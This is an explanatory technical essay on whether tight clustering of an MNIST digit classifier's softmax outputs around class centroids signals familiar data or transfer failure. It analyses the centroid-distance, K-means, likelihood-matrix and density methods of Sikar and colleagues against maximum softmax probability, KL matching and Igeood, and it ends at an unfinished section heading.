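# Clustering of a digit classifier's softmax outputs as a sign of familiar data and of transfer failure

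## What is the softmax output space, and which datasets are compared in it?

A digit classifier is a neural network that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. If these probabilities are used as coordinates, each image becomes a point, and the points for images like the training data tend to form ten tight clusters, one per digit. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, proposed measuring how far an output lies from these clusters and treating distant outputs as "unknown", leaving the decision to a person. Someone with a new batch of unlabelled images could extend this idea by checking how tightly the classifier's outputs cluster, and take loose clusters as a sign that the images are unfamiliar and that the classifier will fail on them.

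### From logits to a triangle

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

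pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The softmax output is the list of all n probabilities. Its largest entry is the top probability, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The predicted class is the class with that probability.

Suppose a small network distinguishes only the digits 3, 5 and 8, and gives three images the following invented logits.

| Image | Logits for 3, 5, 8 | Softmax output | Distance to the corner for 3 |
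|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 3 | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.01 |
| A shape between 3 and 5 | 3.1, 3, 0 | 0.513, 0.464, 0.023 | 0.67 |
| A smudge | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.82 |

The three numbers in an output are the coordinates of a point in ordinary space. Because they cannot be negative and must sum to one, every output lies on an equilateral triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The triangle can be drawn on paper with a digit at each corner. The clear 3 is very close to its own corner, the ambiguous shape is near the middle of the side joining 3 and 5, and the smudge is at the centre.

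The formula depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits of the clear 3 leaves its output exactly where it was, so the output carries no information about whether the scores were high or low overall. For the same reason one cannot work back from a probability to its logit. Sikar and colleagues give log(p/(1 − p)) as the way back, but that formula belongs to the case of two classes with the other logit fixed at zero. For the clear 3 it yields about 4.7 instead of 6. (Nothing in their method depends on it.)

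The exponential also magnifies differences between logits. A lead of 5 between two logits makes one probability about 148 times the other, and a lead of 10 makes it about 22,000 times. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can therefore change the output a great deal, and that a flat output like the smudge's is uncommon even for images unrelated to the training data.

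### Ten classes

The triangle is the three-class case of the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With ten classes the simplex has nine dimensions, because the first nine probabilities fix the tenth. At each of its ten corners, one digit has probability one and the other nine have probability zero. Any two corners differ by one in exactly two coordinates, so the distance between them is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. This distance is the same for any number of classes, and no two points of the simplex are farther apart.

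A few distances help describe this nine-dimensional space. An output split evenly between two digits lies 0.71 from each of their corners. The flat output, with 0.1 in every place, lies 0.95 from all ten corners. The corners are all equally far apart, so the corner for 3 is as far from the corner for 8 as from the corner for 1, even though a handwritten 3 looks much more like an 8. Any such similarity the network has learned can show up only in where its outputs fall between the corners.

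Sikar and colleagues measure distances from class centroids, which are the average outputs of correctly classified training images and lie close to the corners. The smallest radius they use is 0.05, about one twenty-eighth of the distance between two corners. In the following sections, a tight cluster means the outputs within a small stated distance like this of a centroid.

### MNIST and the two kinds of shift

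The classifiers train on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is a 28×28 grid of grey pixels with values from 0 for the background to 255 for the stroke. MNIST is old and easy but still in use. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses it as a benchmark, along with two of the datasets below, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

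*The MNIST Database* describes how LeCun, Cortes and Burges built the dataset from scans collected by NIST, the US standards institute. They scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 pixel box and placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28×28 image. NIST had intended the digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and those written by high-school students for testing, but the employees wrote much more cleanly. A classifier trained and tested on that split would have been tested on unfamiliar handwriting. LeCun and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on the choice of sets, so they put digits from both groups into both the training and test sets, with no writer appearing in both. The MNIST test set therefore contains new writers from the same two groups as the training set, and high accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy on any other handwriting.

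Out-of-distribution data, or unfamiliar data, are inputs from a source other than the training distribution. There are two kinds. Under same-class shift, the new images still belong to the trained classes, such as digits that are blurred or in different handwriting. Under new-class shift, the images belong to none of the trained classes, such as a letter or a shoe given to the digit classifier.

Transfer failure means different things under same-class shift and new-class shift. Under same-class shift, it is a large loss of accuracy, for instance from 98% on MNIST's test images to 60% on digits from another source. The size of the loss varies, and measuring it requires labels. It may not occur at all, since a network can classify unfamiliar handwriting accurately. Under new-class shift, failure is certain because the classifier must name one of ten digits and all of them are wrong. The only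 good response to such an image is to decline to classify it, which an ordinary softmax classifier cannot do.

Hendrycks and Gimpel similarly distinguish between predicting whether a classifier will get an image wrong and detecting whether the image comes from another distribution. The two tasks coincide on images from new classes, such as letters, because the classifier gets all of them wrong. Researchers therefore cannot tell from letters alone whether a warning signal responds to unfamiliarity or to error, but they can use digits from another source to find out, provided that the classifier reads some of them correctly.

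### Other digits

USPS is one of several digit collections that were not gathered by MNIST's makers. It contains 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of digits that the US Postal Service scanned from envelopes. The images were straightened and reduced to 16×16 grey pixels, so an experimenter must enlarge them for an MNIST classifier. The digits do not occur equally often (the training images include 1,194 zeros and 542 eights), so overall accuracy on USPS weights the classes differently from accuracy on MNIST.

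The digits in SVHN (Street View House Numbers) differ much more, because they come from photographs of house-number signs, which vary in colour, lighting and lettering. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels. They need to be shrunk and converted to greyscale.

Researchers can also create the shift by altering MNIST. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) applied twelve kinds of damage to the 10,000 test images, including blur, fog, frost, snow, pixelation and several sorts of noise, each at ten strengths. This produced 1.2 million altered images, or 1.21 million with the originals. They tuned the strengths by trial and error until accuracy fell linearly from one level to the next. Because they built in this steady decline, it is useful for testing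 a warning signal but is not evidence of how accuracy declines in practice. Rotation is another common alteration, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so beyond some angle the old label is no longer clearly correct and the shift is no longer purely a same-class shift.

The last source of digits is the English Handwritten Characters set, which contains 550 digits and 2,860 letters. Sikar and colleagues converted them to the MNIST format and then separated the digits from the letters. The digits give a same-class shift and the letters a new-class shift. Because both come from one collection and went through the same conversion, a difference between the two groups is harder to attribute to how the characters were collected or converted.

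### Letters, clothing and photographs

*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) provides a large set of handwritten letters, made by converting the rest of the NIST archive that MNIST came from to 28×28 pixels. Apart from being letters, the images closely resemble MNIST's, though a character can fill nearly the whole frame, whereas MNIST confines it to a smaller box. The paper's table lists 37 classes for the Letters set. According to the accompanying notes, *The EMNIST Dataset* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues), the released set has 26 classes, with capital and small letters combined, and 145,600 characters. Some letters are ambiguous. A handwritten O may be indistinguishable from a zero, and a classifier that outputs "0" has read the shape correctly, but the answer still counts as an error because the label is a letter.

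Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested their classifier on notMNIST, which shows the letters A to J in computer typefaces; Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets; and images of random noise, which have no true class. Kuzushiji-MNIST is less like anything on a Western census form. In *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature*, Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2018) took its characters from 35 Japanese books of the 18th century, with 7,000 images for each of ten syllables in a cursive script. A single class can hold several quite different shapes because the old script had more than one way to write the same syllable.

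In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) used images of products instead of writing. They took 70,000 product photographs from the online shop Zalando, trimmed each picture, shrank its longer side to 28 pixels, sharpened it, centred it, inverted the brightness and converted it to grey. The inversion matters because Zalando photographs its goods against light grey, whereas an MNIST background has the value 0. Without it, the images would differ from a digit classifier's training data in background as well as object. Any conversion involves such choices, and they become part of the shift that an experiment measures.

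CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each is 32×32 pixels, and there are 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Sikar and colleagues reduced the photographs to grey 28×28 images, which were the least digit-like pictures they showed to their digit classifier. They also trained a separate network on the colour versions, which are the familiar data for that network.

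*Morpho-MNIST* (2018) groups datasets related to MNIST by whether they share its source, alter its images or only copy its format. For studying transfer, it is more useful to group them by whether the correct label for their images is one of the ten digits.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Shift for an MNIST classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | Digits from envelopes | 10 | Same-class |
| SVHN | Digits on house-number signs | 10 | Same-class |
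| Corrupted MNIST | MNIST digits with noise, blur or weather effects | 10 | Same-class |
| Rotated MNIST | MNIST digits, turned | 10 | Same-class for small angles |
| English Handwritten, digits | Handwritten digits | 10 | Same-class |
| English Handwritten, letters | Handwritten capital and small letters | 52 | New-class |
| EMNIST Letters | Handwritten letters, cases merged | 26 | New-class |
| notMNIST | Letters A to J in typefaces | 10 | New-class |
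| Omniglot | Handwritten characters of many alphabets | 1,623 | New-class |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | Cursive Japanese syllables | 10 | New-class |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 10 | New-class |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | New-class |

### AUROC

Researchers usually grade a warning signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the score is the top probability, and three familiar images receive 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 while two unfamiliar ones receive 0.98 and 0.70. The familiar image has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

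AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but Hendrycks and Gimpel note that it is not ideal when one group is far larger than the other. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, which would ordinarily go with a high AUROC. Among 1,000 familiar images and 10 unfamiliar ones, it would correctly flag 9 images and wrongly flag 100. AUROC also does not measure how far apart the two groups are. If every familiar image had a top probability of 0.9999 and every unfamiliar one 0.999, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet all the outputs would lie well within 0.05 of a corner and the clusters would look the same.

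### The question

Sikar and colleagues expect outputs for familiar data to fall near the centroids and outputs for unfamiliar data to fall farther away. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that classifiers often "fail silently", giving high-confidence predictions that are badly wrong. Both can be true as tendencies, and it is hard to tell whether a given tight cluster shows that the inputs resemble the training data, that the predictions are right, both, or neither. Its images may be ordinary MNIST digits that the network classifies correctly, or digits from envelopes that are unfamiliar in style but still classified correctly. A sloppy 4 from MNIST may also land near the corner for 9, and so may a letter g, for which no corner is right.

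## How is the clustering measured?

*When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) first described the procedure for measuring distances from class centroids, and Sikar and colleagues developed it further in 2025.

### From the network to the centroids

The digit classifier is a small network with 206,922 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two convolutional layers detect local patterns with 3×3 filters, 16 in the first layer and 32 in the second. The network halves the width and height of each convolutional layer's output. A layer of 128 units then combines the patterns, and a last layer turns the activations of those units (the features) into ten logits. Training took ten passes through the 60,000 MNIST images and about five minutes on a desktop workstation.

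Sikar and colleagues report 98.46% accuracy on the test images and 98.38% on the training images. They seem to have swapped the two figures, since they count 9,838 correct out of 10,000 test images (98.38%) and 59,074 out of 60,000 training images (98.46%). The gap is too small to affect anything that follows.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true digit. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99, and it reaches zero only at the corner, where p = 1. Training therefore keeps pushing outputs towards the corners even after the network classifies the images correctly, which is why tight clusters form there.

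To find the centroid for the digit 6, the researchers take the 5,884 training images of a 6 that the network classifies correctly and average their outputs, one coordinate at a time. They do the same for the other nine digits. They leave the 926 misclassified training images out of the averages.

The centroids are between 1.368 and 1.402 apart, with a mean of 1.389. This is only slightly less than the distance of √2 between two corners, so each centroid must be close to its corner. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine digits, the mean separation corresponds to a probability of about 0.984 for each centroid's own digit. Sikar and colleagues correctly take the wide separation as a sign that the network has spread the classes almost as far apart as it can. However, any network that is confident when it classifies its training images correctly would show the same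 separation, which gives no information about unfamiliar images.

The network classifies each new image as usual, and the program then measures the Euclidean distance from the output to the centroid of the predicted digit. If the distance reaches that digit's threshold, which the researchers set from the distances of misclassified images, the program labels the image "unknown". The method takes very little computation because it adds only ten centroids and ten thresholds to the existing network.

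Among correctly classified training images, the mean distance is 0.0154 for the digits 1 and 6 but 0.0619 for 8, which is also the digit the network misclassifies most often. Sikar and colleagues fitted a straight line relating accuracy to mean distance across the ten digits. On the training images, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra 0.01 of mean distance, and on the test images it fell somewhat less. The line was fitted only to familiar data, so accuracy on a new dataset may not follow it.

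They also applied the procedure to CIFAR-10 with a Vision Transformer, a much larger network of 86.4 million parameters that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The network had already been trained on 14 million other labelled images, and after three passes through the CIFAR-10 training set it reached 99.04% accuracy on the test images.

### What K-means adds

K-means is a standard method for sorting points into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend heavily on where the centres start. Sikar and colleagues start them at the ten class centroids and run the method on the outputs of the correctly classified training images.

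All but two of the roughly 59,000 images fell into the cluster of their own digit. Sikar and colleagues describe this as "high fidelity" between the unsupervised clustering and the supervised classification, and take it as support for using the clusters to judge confidence.

I think most of this agreement follows from the geometry.

 The squared distance from an output to the corner for digit i is

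p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀² + 1 − 2pᵢ.

Only the last term depends on the digit, so the nearest corner is always the corner of the predicted class. The centroids are close to the corners, and the classifier labeled every image in this run correctly, so nearly every output was bound to be nearest to the centroid of its true digit. If the researchers had included the 926 misclassified images, K-means would have put nearly all of them in the clusters of the wrongly predicted digits.

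K-means also hardly changes the centroids. In their paper on the misclassification likelihood matrix, Sikar and colleagues list how far each moved from its starting point. Seven of the ten moved by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, and those for the digits 5, 6 and 8 moved by between 0.00013 and 0.00023. The class averages alone give practically the same centroids, so one could leave K-means out.

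### Image 8688

The two exceptions are training images 8688 and 22561. Both are 6s that the network classifies correctly, but K-means put the first with the 5s and the second with the 8s.

For image 8688, the network gives a probability of 0.491 to 5 and 0.495 to 6, so it predicts 6. Yet the output is slightly closer to the centroid for 5 (a distance of 0.696) than to the centroid for 6 (0.697). Sikar and colleagues noted the mismatch and left it for later investigation.

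If the centroids were exactly at the corners, the mismatch could not occur, because the nearest corner always belongs to the predicted class. It can occur if one centroid is farther in from its corner than the other, because an output halfway between the corners for 5 and 6 is then slightly closer to that centroid. Suppose the centroid for 5 has 0.982 for its own digit and 0.002 for each of the others, while the centroid for 6 has 0.991 and 0.001. These assumed values reproduce both published distances.

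| Reference points | Distance to 5 | Distance to 6 | Nearer digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact corners | 0.710 | 0.704 | 6 |
| Assumed centroids | 0.696 | 0.697 | 5 |
| Published distances | 0.696 | 0.697 | 5 |

When an image's output is split almost evenly between 5 and 6, K-means with these centroids assigns the image to 5 unless the probability of 6 is higher by about 0.005. For image 8688 it is only 0.004 higher, so K-means assigns the image to 5. The two methods therefore disagree only in a very narrow range of outputs, which is consistent with their disagreeing on only two images in the training set.

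Other published figures support this explanation. Most outputs for correctly classified images are very close to the corner, so their typical distance from the centroid is roughly the centroid's distance from the corner. The median distance is 0.0165 for 5 and 0.0081 for 6, a ratio of about two, as in the assumed values. Another training image of a 6, with a probability of 0.993, is 0.0015 from the centroid for 6, so that centroid's probability for 6 must be between about 0.991 and 0.995. The median for 8 is the largest, at 0.0363, and a centroid far from the corner for 8 would explain why image 22561 was assigned to that cluster.

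The centroids for 5, 6 and 8 seem to have moved because the two images changed clusters, not the other way round, as Sikar and colleagues suggested. If every image had started nearest to the centroid of its own digit, K-means would have stopped at once without moving any centroids. The size of the movement also fits this explanation, since adding one image to the 5,339 correctly classified 5s, at a distance of 0.696 from their mean, moves that mean by 0.696/5,340, or 0.00013, which is the published movement for that class.

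### Earlier comparisons of softmax outputs

Chiaroni, Boudiaf and colleagues clustered the softmax outputs of trained networks in *Simplex Clustering via sBeta with Applications to Online Adjustment of Black-Box Predictions* (2022), although Sikar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this did not seem to have been done before. The 2022 method fits a flexible probability density to each cluster, so it can take account of a cluster's shape as well as its centre. Chiaroni and colleagues compared it with existing ways of clustering points on the simplex, and used it to adjust a network's predictions on new data without labels or access to the network's internal workings.

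An even older method, KL matching, builds a template of the typical output for each class and scores a new image by how much its output differs from these templates. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced the method, which measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two outputs p and q, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes. Because the divergence uses ratios, it can reflect a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a minor class, which barely affects the Euclidean distance. In the paper's experiments, KL matching performed about as well as using the largest logit, which was more convenient.

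*Igeood* (2022) also used class centroids to detect out-of-distribution data, with either the KL divergence or the Fisher–Rao distance, which is designed for probability distributions. Adding up the distances to all the centroids generally worked better than taking only the smallest. The procedure of Sikar and colleagues shares its basic idea with these earlier methods but is simpler because it uses a single Euclidean distance.

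### The misclassification likelihood matrix

Centroid distances can also describe which digits the network is likely to confuse. A confusion matrix does this by counting, for each true digit, how often the network predicts each of the others. The misclassification likelihood matrix of Sikar and colleagues uses distances instead of counts. For each true digit y and each other digit c, they find the image of y whose output comes closest to the centroid of c. If D(y, c) is that smallest distance, the entry in the matrix is

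L(y, c) = (1/D(y, c)) / Σ (1/D(y, k)),

where the sum runs over every digit k other than y. Each row adds up to one, and the entry for a digit mistaken for itself is zero.

Sikar and colleagues calculated the matrix from the corrupted MNIST test images, on which average accuracy fell from 97.61% at the mildest level of corruption to 48.83% at the strongest. These images produce many more near misses and errors than the original test set, so the matrix can distinguish between confusions that never occurred in the original set. For example, the network never mistook an original test image of a 0, 1 or 2 for an 8 or 9, but each of these confusions has a small positive value in the matrix. They also proposed computing a separate matrix for each level of corruption, to check whether the same pairs of digits remain easy to confuse as the corruption increases.

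The word "likelihood" is misleading, however. Suppose the image of a 3 closest to the centroid for 5 is 0.02 away from it, and the one closest to the centroid for 8 is 0.005 away. The reciprocals are 50 and 200, so with only these three digits, the matrix's row for 3 has 0.2 for 5 and 0.8 for 8. These values would be the same even if the network mistook five hundred 3s for 5s and only one for an 8, because each distance comes from a single image. Since every row adds up to one, a digit that the network almost never misclassifies can also have the same row as one it misclassifies half the time.

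Matrices from datasets of different sizes are also hard to compare, because adding images can lower a smallest distance but never raise it. Sikar and colleagues found that the matrix and the original test set both showed that the network tends to mistake 7 for 2, but the matrix had no high value for mistaking 9 for 7, the most common error on that test set. The corruptions may have changed which errors are common, so this comparison is not a clean test of the matrix. The calculation requires the true digit of every image, so it cannot be done on an unlabelled dataset.

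### Density

In 2025 Sikar and colleagues added a measure that needs no labels for the new images. They count the outputs within a radius r of a centroid and divide by the volume of a ball with that radius. In n dimensions the volume is

V = πⁿᐟ² rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. They use ten dimensions, one for each probability, and the formula then becomes about 2.55 × r¹⁰. At a radius of 0.05 the volume is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is why the densities come out so large. For the ring-shaped region between two radii, they divide the difference between the two counts by the difference between the two volumes.

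One problem is that the simplex has nine dimensions, but the formula divides by the volume of a ten-dimensional ball. The mistake is easier to picture with dots spread evenly over a sheet of paper. Halving the radius of a circle on the sheet leaves a quarter of the dots inside it, but halving the radius of a ball leaves an eighth of its volume. Dividing the number of dots by the ball's volume would therefore make the density appear to double. The same would happen each time the radius halved for outputs spread evenly through a nine-dimensional region, so part of any rise in density towards a centroid comes from the formula.

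Much of the ball is also outside the simplex. A disc centred on a corner of the triangle has a sixth of its area inside the triangle. For a nine-dimensional ball centred on a corner of the ten-class simplex, the fraction inside is less than 1/512. The centroids are slightly inside their corners, at different depths, so this fraction varies between digits. Densities around different centroids are therefore not strictly comparable.

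Neither of these faults changes which of two datasets has the higher density when both are measured around the same centroids at the same radius, because both counts are divided by the same volume. But this also means the density adds no information to the count, which depends on how many images the dataset contains. Dataset size has a large effect when comparing the digit classifier's outputs for the 50,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs with those for the 550 digits from the English Handwritten set.

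| Dataset | Outputs within 0.05 | Share of dataset | Published density | Density divided by dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,513 of 50,000 | 3.0% | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Handwritten digits | 373 of 550 | 67.8% | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹² |

By the published measure, the photographs cluster about four times as densely as the digits. Dividing by dataset size reverses the result, with the digits clustering about 22 times as densely as the photographs. The share of outputs within a stated radius gives the same corrected comparison without requiring a volume.

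The published figures also contain a misprint that affects calculations of these shares. For the Vision Transformer on its own CIFAR-10 photographs, the table gives 19,423 outputs within 0.05, but the text gives 49,423. Only 49,423 fits the published density and the published share of 98.8%.

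## Does the distance say more than the highest probability?

Counting the outputs within a small radius of a centroid may just be an indirect way of counting confident predictions. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used the top probability, which requires no centroids, to detect errors and unfamiliar images. Sikar and colleagues compare centroid distance with accuracy but not with the top probability. The geometry of the simplex limits how much centroid distance and the top probability can differ.

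### How closely the two agree

Take an output with top probability m among K classes, and measure its distance d to the corner of the predicted class. The predicted class falls short of one by 1 − m, and the other K − 1 classes share exactly that amount. If their probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, then

d² = (1 − m)² + q₁² + q₂² + …

For a fixed m, the sum of the squared q's is smallest when the other classes share 1 − m equally, which gives (1 − m)²/(K − 1). It is largest when a single rival has all of it, which gives (1 − m)². (This is possible only if m is at least one half, because otherwise the rival would be the predicted class.) The distance therefore lies between two multiples of 1 − m:

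(1 − m)√(K/(K − 1)) ≤ d ≤ (1 − m)√2.

With ten classes, the Euclidean distance from an output to the nearest corner is between 1.054 and 1.414 times the gap between its highest probability and 1. Each radius around a corner therefore corresponds to a narrow band of highest probabilities, with outputs above the band always inside the radius and outputs below it always outside.

| Radius around the corner | Always outside if the top probability is below | Always inside if it is above |
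|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.929 |
| 0.3 | 0.715 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.646 |
| 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.505 |

At the smallest radius, the distance adds information only for outputs with a top probability between 0.953 and 0.965. For all others, the top probability alone determines whether the output is in the cluster.

The bounds also limit how differently the two measures can rank images. If the leftover probability 1 − m of one image is more than 1.34 times (1.414/1.054) that of another, both measures rank them the same way. For example, an output with a top probability of 0.98 is always farther from its corner than one with 0.99. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so the two measures will usually have similar AUROCs unless many of the images have nearly equal top probabilities.

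Any differences between the rankings come from how the leftover probability is spread. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.6. If a single rival has the other 0.4, the distance is 0.57, but if nine digits share it equally, the distance is only 0.42. Even an image with a top probability of 0.55 would be closer to its corner than the first image if its leftover probability were spread evenly, with a distance of 0.47. The distance may well rank such images in the wrong order for finding unfamiliar ones, because a sloppy 4 that could be a 9 is an ordinary MNIST image, while a little probability on every digit is harder to explain as ordinary handwriting.

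Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a related measure, the KL divergence of the output from the uniform distribution. This equals log K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes, so it uses all the probabilities. Across their experiments, its AUROCs were highly correlated with those of the top probability, and they kept the top probability as the simpler measure.

### Centroids that are not at the corners

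The bounds are for distances from corners, but Sikar and colleagues measure distances from centroids, which lie slightly inside the corners. By the triangle inequality, moving the reference point by δ changes any distance by at most δ, so the bounds hold for a centroid once they are widened by its distance from the corner.

For most digits this correction is small. With the centroid values assumed for image 8688, the centroid for 6 is about 0.009 from its corner and the centroid for 5 is about 0.019 from its corner, both slightly more than the median distances for those digits. The larger median for 8 suggests its centroid is 0.04 or more from the corner, so the correction may be as large as the 0.05 radius.

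This weakens the link between distance and top probability in the smallest cluster. With a correction of 0.009, an output predicted as a 6 is certain to be inside the 0.05 radius if its top probability is above 0.971, and certain to be outside if it is below 0.944. For an 8, with a correction of 0.04, these thresholds are 0.993 and 0.915. If the centroid for 8 were just over 0.05 from its corner, an output with all its probability on 8 would fall outside the radius.

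Centroid distance is not smallest where confidence is highest. An output for 8 with a top probability of 0.96 can be closer to its centroid than one with 0.9999. This happens because the centroid is an average of outputs, and there is no obvious reason why the more confident image should be less reliable. At larger radii the difference hardly matters.

### Where the threshold of 0.7 comes from

The program labels an image "unknown" when its distance to the class centroid reaches a threshold. Each digit's threshold is the smallest distance from a misclassified image to the class centroid. In 2024, Sikar and colleagues wrote that they expected predictions below the threshold to be 100% accurate. On the training images, the ten thresholds range from 0.685 (for 8) to 0.725 (for 1).

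The published counts show that "the class centroid" of a misclassified image is the centroid of its true digit, not its predicted one. The row for 0 has 5,890 correct and 33 incorrect predictions, which add up to 5,923, the number of zeros in the training set. The distances also support this reading. An output can be at most 0.95 from the corner of its predicted class, which is the distance for a flat output, yet the table lists misclassified images at distances of up to 1.40.

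Once the distance is to the true digit, a threshold near 0.7 follows from geometry. The corner of the predicted class is always at least as close to the output as the corner of the true class. These two corners are √2 apart, so by the triangle inequality

√2 ≤ (distance to true corner) + (distance to predicted corner) ≤ 2 × (distance to true corner).

A misclassified output is therefore at least √2/2 = 0.707 from its true corner. It comes closest when the true digit and one other digit each have a probability of one half. With tens or hundreds of errors per digit, the smallest distance will be close to this limit. All ten training thresholds are within 0.022 of it, and those slightly below it fit the correction for centroids inside their corners. On the test set, where there are far fewer errors, the smallest distances are less regular. The smallest is 0.792 for the three misclassified zeros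 and 0.848 for the nine misclassified fives.

In any softmax classifier, whatever its training data, a correctly classified output can be more than 0.707 from its corner only if its top probability is below one half. Sikar and colleagues report that only 0.04% of correctly classified test images are at or beyond the threshold, both for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 with the Vision Transformer. They take this as a sign of consistency, but it mostly shows that both networks rarely classify an image correctly with so little confidence.

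In use, the program has only the predicted class, not the true one, so it has to measure the distance to the predicted class's centroid. By the upper bound, every output with a top probability above one half is within 0.707 of the corner for its predicted class. If we ignore the small difference between centroids and corners, the threshold accepts all of these outputs, right or wrong, along with some whose top probability is as low as 0.33.

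In the figures that Sikar and colleagues published in 2025, only about 75 of the 60,000 MNIST training outputs are more than 0.7 from the centroid of the predicted digit, but the network misclassifies 926 of these images. Even if every rejected prediction were wrong, a cut-off of 0.7 would accept about 850 errors, and accuracy on the accepted images would rise only from 98.46% to 98.58%. The same cut-off accepts 97.4% of the English letters and 85.5% of the greyscale photographs, all of which the network gets wrong.

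A threshold based on the predicted class would have to be much smaller. Sikar and colleagues report 632 correct training predictions for every wrong one within a radius of 0.05, so about 87 of the 55,056 outputs inside that radius are errors. Excluding every training error would require an even smaller radius, and the program would then defer more than 8% of the familiar images.

Lowering the threshold does make the method useful for rejecting doubtful predictions, but it also rejects some correct ones, and the share differs between digits. In the 2024 experiments, a tenth of the original threshold, or about 0.07, accepted more than 97% of the correctly classified zeros and ones but only 84% of the eights. Around a corner, that radius corresponds to a top probability between 0.93 and 0.95, so a cut-off on the top probability would reject nearly the same predictions.

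### Using the small probabilities

In their paper on the misclassification likelihood matrix, Sikar and colleagues argue that keeping only the top probability discards most of the information in the output. The other nine probabilities may well be informative, but they barely affect Euclidean distance when they are small. KL matching and *Igeood* are more sensitive to small probabilities.

In KL matching, the template dₖ for class k is the average softmax output of the validation images that the network assigns to k, so building it needs no labels. The score of a new output p is its KL divergence from the closest template:

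score = minₖ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/dₖ,ᵢ).

*Igeood* uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two softmax outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … + √(p_K q_K)).

The probabilities in an output add up to one, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius one. The formula gives twice the angle between two such points. Taking square roots enlarges small probabilities; for example, 0.0001 becomes 0.01.

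Whether the distance adds information beyond the highest probability depends more on the reference point q than on the distance formula. If q is a corner, only one term of the sum remains and the Fisher–Rao distance is 2 arccos √m, which depends only on the top probability m. Any further information comes from the template's small probabilities, which show which mistakes are normal for each class.

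Suppose the typical output for a 4 has 0.97 for 4, 0.02 for 9 and 0.00125 for each of the other eight digits. Two new images both have a top probability of 0.9 for the digit 4. The remaining 0.1 is on the digit 9 for the first image and on the digit 0 for the second.

| Measure | Other 0.1 on 9 | Other 0.1 on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Euclidean distance to the corner for 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
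| Euclidean distance to the template | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Fisher–Rao distance to the template | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence from the template | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The top probability and the corner distance cannot distinguish these images. The Euclidean distance to the template separates them slightly, while the KL divergence is four times as large for the second image. 4s often look a little like 9s but rarely like 0s, so KL matching can flag the second image.

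In *Igeood*, the centroid of a class is the point with the smallest average Fisher–Rao distance to the training images of that class, and an image's final score is the sum of its distances to all the centroids. A low sum marks the image as unfamiliar. A simple case with ten classes and the centroids at the corners shows why. A fully confident output is at distance zero from one corner and π from the other nine, for a total of 28.3, while the flat output has a total of 25.0.

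In this idealised case, the sum also fails to detect confusion between two classes. If two digits share all the probability, their distances add up to π whatever the split, so a shape halfway between 4 and 9 gets the same score as a perfect 4. The sum falls only when three or more digits have some probability, so it responds to the even spread, which Euclidean distance penalises less than a split between two digits. In practice, the centroids are not exactly at the corners. *Igeood* also divides the logits by a temperature, usually between 1 and 6, which raises the small probabilities and gives them more influence.

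### Do they beat the top probability?

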